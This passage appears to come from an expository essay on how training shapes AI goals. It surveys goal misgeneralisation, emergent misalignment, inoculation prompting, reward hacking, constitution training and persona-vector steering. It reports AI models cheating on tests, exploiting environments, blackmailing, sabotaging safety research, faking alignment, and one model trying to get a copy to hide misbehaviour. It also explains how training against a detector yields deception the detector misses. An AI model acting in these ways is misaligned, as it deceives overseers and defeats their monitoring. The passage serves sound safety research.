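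The effects of losing control might not show immediately. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a population of AIs keeps its old mixture of traits for a while after humans stop selecting it, so its early behaviour may be much better than what selection will eventually sustain. How long this lasts depends on how quickly new generations appear. A selfish variant with a 1% advantage would take about 460 generations to become common. That would be about 460 years at one new model a year, but about 15 months if AIs produced a new generation every day.

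## Experiments in which training gave a model aims nobody chose

If the arguments so far are right, a trained network may pursue something that was only correlated with its reward. Researchers have produced networks that appear to do this, first in simple video games and later in large language models. It is often hard to tell how much these results reveal about what a network wants, because experimenters can observe only what it does.

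### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning. The agents saw the screen's pixels and got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a route. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

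The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. They contrast this with cases where an agent becomes incompetent, and so may have accidents but can't skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

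Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows some fixed policy $d$ without a goal. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent scores badly in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a small grid, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 7%. The calculation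 is impractical for anything much larger than a grid.

An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its score in the moved-coin test can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, not because it sought out the coin.

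Langosco and colleagues also varied the training. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test. This is surprising, because those levels hardly affect an agent's average score. If an agent that ignores coins still gets 55.5% of the moved ones, and always gets the rest, it loses only

$$0.02\times(1-0.555)\approx 0.9\%$$

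of the available reward. The few unusual levels did the same job as the messy room with the flattering photograph: they were the only ones in which the two goals led to different scores.

It is hard to know in advance how much variety in training is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere else. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent was a mouse in a maze, with the cheese at first always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within gradually larger regions near that corner, the mouse kept using location as its guide until the region was quite large.

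*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal has a regret of 1 in one level out of 1,000 and no regret in the others. Its average regret is 0.001, so ordinary training may do little to correct the goal, but its worst-case regret is still 1. The paper proves that an agent trained to make its worst-case regret small will be robust to this kind of failure, whereas maximising the average score can leave the wrong goal in place if the levels that reveal it are rare enough. The method still needs those levels to be in the set that training can draw on.

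### What does the agent want?

The CoinRun agent seems to want to go right, but the experiment with the moved coin doesn't rule out that it was looking for the tall wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

The training set-up had two learned components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic helps to train it by estimating how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was at the wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor it had helped to train ran past the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. The system as a whole may therefore have had no single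 goal.

A second maze experiment gave even less reason to call either goal the right one. In training, the agent got its reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line was in its way. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the game presented the two features.

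A model can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In a game with keys and chests, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

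Langosco and colleagues compare this to people who care more about food than about their number of descendants. They expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler to represent than the intended goal or that bring reward more often, as with the rewards that helped the simulated bird find worms. Their agents clearly show that competent behaviour can serve the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. But "goal" here only summarises how the agents behaved in a few kinds of level. The researchers say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and an agent could run to the right without representing any aim.

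### A narrow lesson with wide effects

A large language model starts further training with more knowledge than a game-playing agent does. It has already been trained on text about villains, saints, careless programmers and helpful assistants, so a few new examples can change its behaviour far beyond the task they illustrate.

Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In their examples, an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The resulting models gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code and were more likely to express hostility to humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nothing in the examples was about hostility.

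Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant wrote flawed code for an educational purpose. The wider change mostly didn't appear in these models, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who writes it. An assistant who quietly gives a customer flawed code is probably dishonest, but there is nothing dishonest about supplying the same code for a security class.

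Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model also became somewhat misaligned when they fine-tuned it on answers that expressed unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the strange answers as a sign of some sort of bad intent, though they don't show this directly.

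The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), mainly at the largest sizes. It also cites a study by Dickson in which misaligned answers stayed well below 1%, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Even the educational version raised the rate significantly in that study, so the harmless reason doesn't always remove the effect completely.

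Some apparent misalignment may just be damage to the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen different sets of examples. All eight gave fewer coherent answers afterwards, and in the worst case the share fell by more than 26 percentage points. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% on the benchmark's tests, so a high rate afterwards is little evidence of what the fine-tuning did. One model showed no clear effect. The loss of coherence didn't correlate with how susceptible a model was, which suggests the two are separate results of the same training.

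A model's earlier training seems to determine much of how narrow fine-tuning affects it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it which questions would later get misaligned answers. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming more broadly misaligned, but found no strong example. Such a solution may still exist, but training didn't readily reach one.

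Fine-tuning on flawed code affected more than the code these models wrote. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven, and a model that answers one question in a hostile way may answer the next one normally. A model with a stable set of evil values would presumably apply them more consistently. The experiments fit the idea that fine-tuning made the models more likely to play an unpleasant character they could already play.

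### Asking for the behaviour in advance

If the educational reason protects a model, developers might be able to protect it deliberately. Tan and colleagues call their method inoculation prompting. They leave the training examples unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. They fine-tune the model on the result, then test it without the instruction.

Their simplest experiment used arithmetic problems with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. When the training answers stayed the same but every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often still in capitals. With the same answers and an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

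The method also worked when only some of the examples had the unwanted trait. In another set, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably used French.

To prevent emergent misalignment, researchers told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced misalignment after training on flawed code, reward hacking and unusual tastes, while the model kept the narrow habit it learned from the examples. The effect depended on the instruction's meaning. An instruction that described the coding flaws also worked, but a similar one that left out the flaws did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

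Tan and colleagues think an inoculated example is less surprising to the model, which leaves training less to correct. A small model makes the idea concrete. Suppose $\theta$ is a model's general readiness to show a trait, and $\phi$ is how much a given instruction adds to it. The chance that the model shows the trait is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}\ \text{without the instruction},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\phi)}}\ \text{with it}$$

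Suppose $\theta$ starts at −3, so the model shows the trait about 5% of the time, and training on examples of the trait raises this to 95% in the training situation. If the instruction is present during training, gradient descent moves $\theta$ and $\phi$ by equal amounts, because both contribute equally to the answer.

| Instruction during training | Starting value of φ | Chance of the trait in the training situation at the start | Chance of the trait without the instruction at the end |
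|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 95% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| A request for the trait | 5 | 88% | 8% |

Without an instruction, everything the model learns goes into its general tendency. With an instruction requesting the trait, the model already does nearly what the examples show, so training barely changes it. In all three rows, the trained model behaves identically on the training examples, so those examples alone would not reveal the difference.

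The middle row points to a problem with such experiments. Even a fixed sentence unrelated to the trait can absorb part of the learning, because the model learns to show the trait when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They studied seven inoculation set-ups and concluded that researchers can misread results if they don't control for the change of instructions between training and testing. Varying the wording of the inoculation instruction reduced conditionalisation and could bring back the wanted traits, but it also brought back some unwanted ones.

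Conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the meaningless string did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment in Tan and colleagues' experiment. They also taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. Without that training, the model would have had no reason to connect Bob with Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, whom the model associated with capital letters.

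Similarly, someone who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually start lying to her friends, because she understands that bluffing is part of the game. This comparison makes inoculation less strange, but it may also make it sound more reassuring than it is. The inoculated models could still give malicious answers if a later instruction brought them out. To the researchers' surprise, even an instruction that only concerned writing code could do this. The training changed the circumstances in which the models showed the trait but didn't remove their ability to show it, and it gives no direct evidence that they came to dislike harming people.

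### When a model learns to cheat

Unlike fine-tuning on examples, which shows a model exactly what to write, reinforcement learning requires the model to find its own way to earn the reward, which makes reward hacking possible. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

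MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with weaknesses that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The models first learned about possible hacks from instructions or specially written documents. Once they had learned to reward hack, they also behaved badly in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Of the several remedies the researchers tried, the most reliable was telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Those models still hacked, but they didn't develop the wider misalignment.

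Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, and with tasks that other researchers can inspect. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong and a correct program would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before any test ran, or by storing and returning the expected answers. Its instructions described these hacks. In one group of runs, the instructions added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", or something similar.

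The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from long conversations in which another AI tried to draw out misconduct. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could harm people at an imaginary company to protect itself or increase its influence. AI judges assigned all ten scores on a scale that effectively runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Did the model learn to hack? | Misalignment afterwards |
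|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the weaknesses repaired | No | No comparable rise |
| Hackable tasks | Yes, nearly always by the end | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Hackable tasks, with hacking described as permitted | Yes | About the same as for models that never learned to hack |
| Documents in favour of hacking, then hackable tasks | Yes, and sooner | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

Misalignment rose at about the time a model began to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never found the hacks, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible.

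The permitted arm matters most for the question of what selection can do. The models in the second and third rows ended up passing the same tests by the same methods, but they behaved differently elsewhere. This is consistent with the rule that training can only select on behaviour, because the policy gradient strengthens an action *given a situation*, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the model's instructions are part of the situation. Using the same hack is disobedience in one run and compliance in the other, so training strengthens different computations even though the reward is identical.

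Developers can use an instruction to change what a language model learns from training, because the model understands the instruction before it learns the lesson. Evolution and animal breeding have nothing quite like this. A breeder can't explain to a fox that biting is acceptable during today's test and expect the explanation to change what the fox learns from biting.

### Believing the explanation

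A developer can't add an instruction to later training done by someone else. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether a model could carry the protective belief into that training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, styled as news articles and other ordinary texts, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. They trained the model on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, before it began the hackable tasks.

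By the usual tests, the model accepted the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept this view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacked programs. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher on misalignment than all five ordinary runs. Chance alone would produce this result about once in 126 times, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

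One of the scenarios had already shown more misconduct after training on the documents alone. The result remained when the researchers excluded that scenario, though the probability of getting it by chance rose to 1.6%. They suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment, outweighing any protective effect. Perhaps the model learned to say approving things about hacking while the older association still influenced what it learned next.

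Training on documents could change what a model learned later when there was no such association to overcome. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model made no such connection, and learning to hack didn't noticeably change its moral judgements. The model trained on the documents gave many more answers based on consequences after it learned to hack. The first set of documents therefore probably didn't fail simply because training on documents has no lasting effect.

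Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that a model's approval of an idea is poor evidence of how the model will generalise from later training, so asking a model what it values is not enough to find out. The experiment doesn't show that developers who train a model on written principles will fail. It used one model and one kind of task, and its documents were a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining, while those developers use other texts and often far more of them.

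Other experiments have had weaker results. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication with different open models found no measurable benefit from inoculation instructions. Some open models trained on a wide range of hackable coding tasks have hacked rewards frequently but behaved almost normally elsewhere. These models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a new view of themselves. Nobody yet knows which features of the model, the tasks or the earlier training determine whether cheating spreads to other behaviour.

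Even in the experiments with a strong effect, "misaligned" is a judgement about how the model behaved in tests. A model that acts against a colleague in an imaginary company may want influence, or it may be continuing the story of an AI that has already started to cheat. The inoculation results somewhat favour the second kind of explanation, because one sentence in the instructions is more likely to change what the model takes its cheating to mean than to remove a settled desire for power. But a model that plays such a character in most situations could do as much harm as a model with desires of its own.

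### Cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol

Commercial models still cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up for this kind of agent. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

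METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The amount of cheating made this nearly impossible:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
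| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), explains why this kind of behaviour is hard to train away. A score compresses everything developers care about into one number, so it can't distinguish the different ways of earning that number. A flawed grader may give a valid proof and an invented one the same mark. As training pushes harder on the score, it tends to find the easiest way to earn it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may go on to learn a general strategy of treating the grader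 as something separate from the task. Such a strategy would be closer to a motive than a collection of tricks is, but high scores and successful hacks can't establish that a model has learned it.

A better grader could catch the invented proof, but that wouldn't show why the model invented it. GPT-5.6 Sol might extract a hidden answer because it wants a high score, because a high score would serve some long-term goal, or because it has learned to like finished tasks. It might also be acting out of habit with no clear aim, as the CoinRun agent may have been. METR sensibly defines cheating only by what the model does, so its figures can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities. They also don't provide the evidence that Turner asked for before calling a model a reward optimizer.

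Telling a model that nobody will score its work might show whether it cheats to get the score or out of habit. A model that wanted the score would have less reason to cheat if it believed this, while one with a habit of cheating would probably continue. But METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment and was well aware of its situation, so it might well suspect that the promise of no score was part of another test.

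The model's written reasoning is further evidence. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning and says it avoids training the model to make the reasoning look good, since that would encourage the model to hide its intentions. Reasoning that mentions the grader just before a hack is better evidence of a motive than the hack itself. It isn't decisive, because a model can use a familiar trick without writing down why.

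GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in ways the tasks ruled out, so its case is closer to the uninoculated experiments than to those that permitted cheating. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Given the experiments, learning to cheat may have made the model dishonest more generally, but METR's report doesn't test this, and the concealment may have come from some other part of the training.

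METR found some reassurance in how open the misbehaviour was, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these incidents, it would probably also catch more serious ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less. Training that punishes every detected hack equally favours models that don't hack and models whose hacks nobody detects. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be reassuring only if developers had some other way to tell the two apart. METR published its assessment under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text, though it says this didn't change its conclusions.

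## Shaping a model's values by means other than scoring its behaviour

Natural selection could change what animals wanted only by letting some of them leave more offspring than others. Even when developers can't tell from a model's scores why it cheats, they can write down the values they hope for and explain them to the model, choose what it reads about AI before it becomes an assistant, or alter the activity inside the network. Most of these methods still use gradient descent, but often to make the model better at predicting text that the developers chose, rather than better at performing a task.

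### Teaching the reasons as well as the answers

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), earlier versions listed separate rules, while this one explains the reason for each principle so that Claude can apply it to new situations. A few absolute prohibitions remain, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). During training, the company uses the document to generate example conversations and to rank possible responses.

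Anthropic says that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a similar claim in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of conversations.

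| Extra training data | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does the right thing (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it does the right thing and is more likely to discuss its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

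The AI behaves well in every example in the second and third rows. To get the responses for the third row, the researchers gave the model instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training on the responses.

This might work partly because many motives can lead to the same correct choice. If the training text also gives the reason for the choice, gradient descent makes the network more likely to produce both. In the tidy-room example, this would be like telling the network that the room matters and the photograph doesn't.

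In the advice data in the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion, yet Kutasov and colleagues needed only 1/28 as much of this data to get the same result. Most of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each draft answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

These "reasons" are explanations that the model writes for the user, since the researchers had turned off its separate private reasoning. So the experiment shows that learning to write good ethical explanations improved the model's behaviour in tests, but it doesn't show that the explanations describe what causes the behaviour. The temporary instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways. A partial repeat with 8,000 conversations in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

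Developers trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere when developers have trained it on the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

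### Changing what a model reads about AI

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4 blackmailed people because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They think that when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on the text about AIs in its training data, much of it science fiction. In one of the sabotage scenarios, the model behaved worse when it was given a name other than Claude.

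Several writers had worried, in *The void* and similar essays, that stories about dangerous AIs might help to produce them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the models differed mainly in their training text about AI. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but always had some attraction, such as gaining more resources or avoiding a shutdown.

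For some of the questions, the researchers had written training documents about AIs in similar situations, roughly 2,800 per question for each kind of behaviour. They wrote none for the rest.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
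| The usual amount, plus 1% about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus 1% about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters because a model could do well on the first set by remembering which answer the documents favoured. The good documents helped just as much with new situations. But the two sets are fairly similar tests, since Claude wrote both and both offered the same kind of choice between two actions.

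Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good documents an AI considers the harmful action and rejects it, while a model that has read almost nothing about AIs in such situations may never have encountered the relevant considerations.

All the models then went through the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra stories about *misaligned* AIs also did better than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

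Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much text, gave a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

The models were small, and the researchers had the budget for only one run of each kind. They also didn't try the long reinforcement learning on coding and reasoning tasks that commercial models go through. The good documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so later training can still undo some of what pretraining achieves.

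### Altering the activity inside the network

Genes can't easily locate a concept that a brain has yet to learn, but developers can wait until a network has learned the concept and then look for it in the network. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do this for character traits, using what they call persona vectors.

At each layer, a language model turns the text it is reading into a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the vector for a trait, researchers get the model to produce some responses that show the trait and some that don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the vector as the difference between the two averages:

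$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{trait}}-\bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer. Researchers can watch how far the activations move along $v$ to monitor the trait, or steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

In preventative steering, developers add a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training examples call for a flattery level of 10. Ordinarily, the model's parameters have to learn all 10. If the vector supplies 8, the parameters only need to learn 2, and 2 is what remains when the developers remove the vector. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, with an instruction in place of the vector.

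Real models don't follow this arithmetic very closely. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three open models on examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). The original models scored between 4% and 34% for these traits, and fine-tuning without steering raised the scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering the researchers tried, the scores were:

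| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% |

Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests. On one test, the share of these requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% to 4%. Part of this side effect may only have undone damage from the fine-tuning, which seems to have weakened the model's refusals. When steered against sycophancy, the larger Qwen model complied with more unsafe requests on one test (59%, up from 42%) but did slightly better on another.

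Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as Tang and colleagues varied the steering strength, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the other effects of steering. The researchers did one run at each strength, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Other researchers have found similar problems with steering in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others and found that it often changed many of them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that, in both models it tested, none of the current steering methods offered a better balance of benefits and side effects than asking the model for the behaviour. Later fine-tuning can also undo the effect of steering built into a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026)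 found that the change to the weights survives almost intact in such cases, but the model learns to work around it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recommends using persona vectors to examine what training has produced rather than to adjust a model's traits. Some of these vectors form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors early in pretraining and found that most could still steer the finished assistant, although early vectors for "evil" had little effect in one of the models.

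### Training against a detector

If a vector can reveal that a model is deceiving someone, developers could penalise the model whenever the vector detects deception. Yudkowsky warned against this in *AGI Ruin*, because such a penalty favours both honest thoughts and dishonest thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique".

A small example shows how it can go wrong. Suppose a model writes advertisements, and exaggeration sells. Two internal features, $u$ and $v$, both make it exaggerate, and the sales score is best when they add up to 1. A detector that developers built by studying the model reads only $u$, because that is the feature the model was using at the time. Training minimises

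$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(u+v-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$$

where the first term is lost sales and the second is the penalty from the detector. The model starts at $u=1$, $v=0$, and each step of gradient descent has size 0.1.

| Steps | Detector reading ($u$) | Actual exaggeration ($u+v$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At first the model exaggerates less. Then $v$ takes over, and after 100 steps the model exaggerates as much as before while the detector picks up almost nothing. This happened without any planning by the model, because the sales score still rewarded exaggeration and the second feature was the only way to get that reward without the penalty. If the sales score hadn't rewarded exaggeration, the penalty would have removed it and $v$ would have stayed at zero.

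So the danger should depend on how strongly the rest of training favours the behaviour and how easily the model can represent it differently. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested a mild case. It trained a model with a billion parameters against one set of detectors for toxic language, then checked whether separately trained detectors still worked. One version of this training preserved the detectors' accuracy better than training against an ordinary classifier of the model's output. But toxic language is much easier to recognise than a secret plan, and a model this small has no such plan to hide.

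*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the method might help a great deal with safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out. This supports running experiments, not using the method on the most capable models now. Developers can also lose a source of evidence by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting training influence the written reasoning it relies on to monitor its models.

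### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The human brain seems to do something like the forbidden technique. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so a learned belief can set off an inborn reward or punishment. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) asks why people's beliefs don't simply change to avoid the punishment.

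His answer is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change with reward. In the simplest version, how much a person wants a plan is

$$V=w\cdot b$$

where $b$ represents her thoughts about the plan and $w$ is the weight she puts on each of them. The inborn circuit reads $b$, but the reward it produces changes only $w$. In the advertising example, $u$ and $v$ would belong to $b$, so the penalty could make the model want to exaggerate less but couldn't directly change how it represented exaggeration. A language model has no such division, because gradient descent can change all of its parameters to reduce a single error.

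Byrnes soon added the correction that if the system happens to find a way of deceiving that the detector misses, reward will strengthen it like any other successful action. People do something similar when they avoid looking at a beggar they know is there, so that they don't feel his presence.

In an earlier essay, Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, had considered how long reward should go on changing a system's desires. He has in mind a future "brain-like" AI that learns what to want through a rule along these lines:

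$$\Delta V=\alpha\,(r-V)$$

Each time the AI does something, its desire to do it again, $V$, moves towards the reward $r$ at a rate $\alpha$. With enough experience, the AI's desires match its rewards very closely, including any mistakes in them. Suppose that breaking a rule unnoticed brings a reward of 1, that getting caught brings −5, and that overseers catch one breach in ten. The average reward is

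$$0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=0.4$$

so the AI learns to like breaking rules. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. His more extreme example is an AI that gets reward from human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give it.

One remedy is to set $\alpha$ to zero while the AI's desires are still good, so that they stop changing. The AI might even prevent changes itself, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. But an AI with bad desires could protect them in the same way. And if the updates stop too early, the AI's desires will depend on accidents in the order of its experiences, and it will have to decide by itself how its old ideas apply to things it has never encountered. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting and offers no neat solution.

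He thinks evolution found a partial one. Suppose a powerful being offers you a cup of bubble tea for your spouse if you press a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. An AI with the rewards above would learn to press such buttons, because only getting caught lowers its reward. Most people would refuse, because the thought of the aliens is itself unpleasant. If merely thinking about the harm brought a reward of −1, the average reward for breaking the rule in the earlier example would fall from 0.4 to −0.6.

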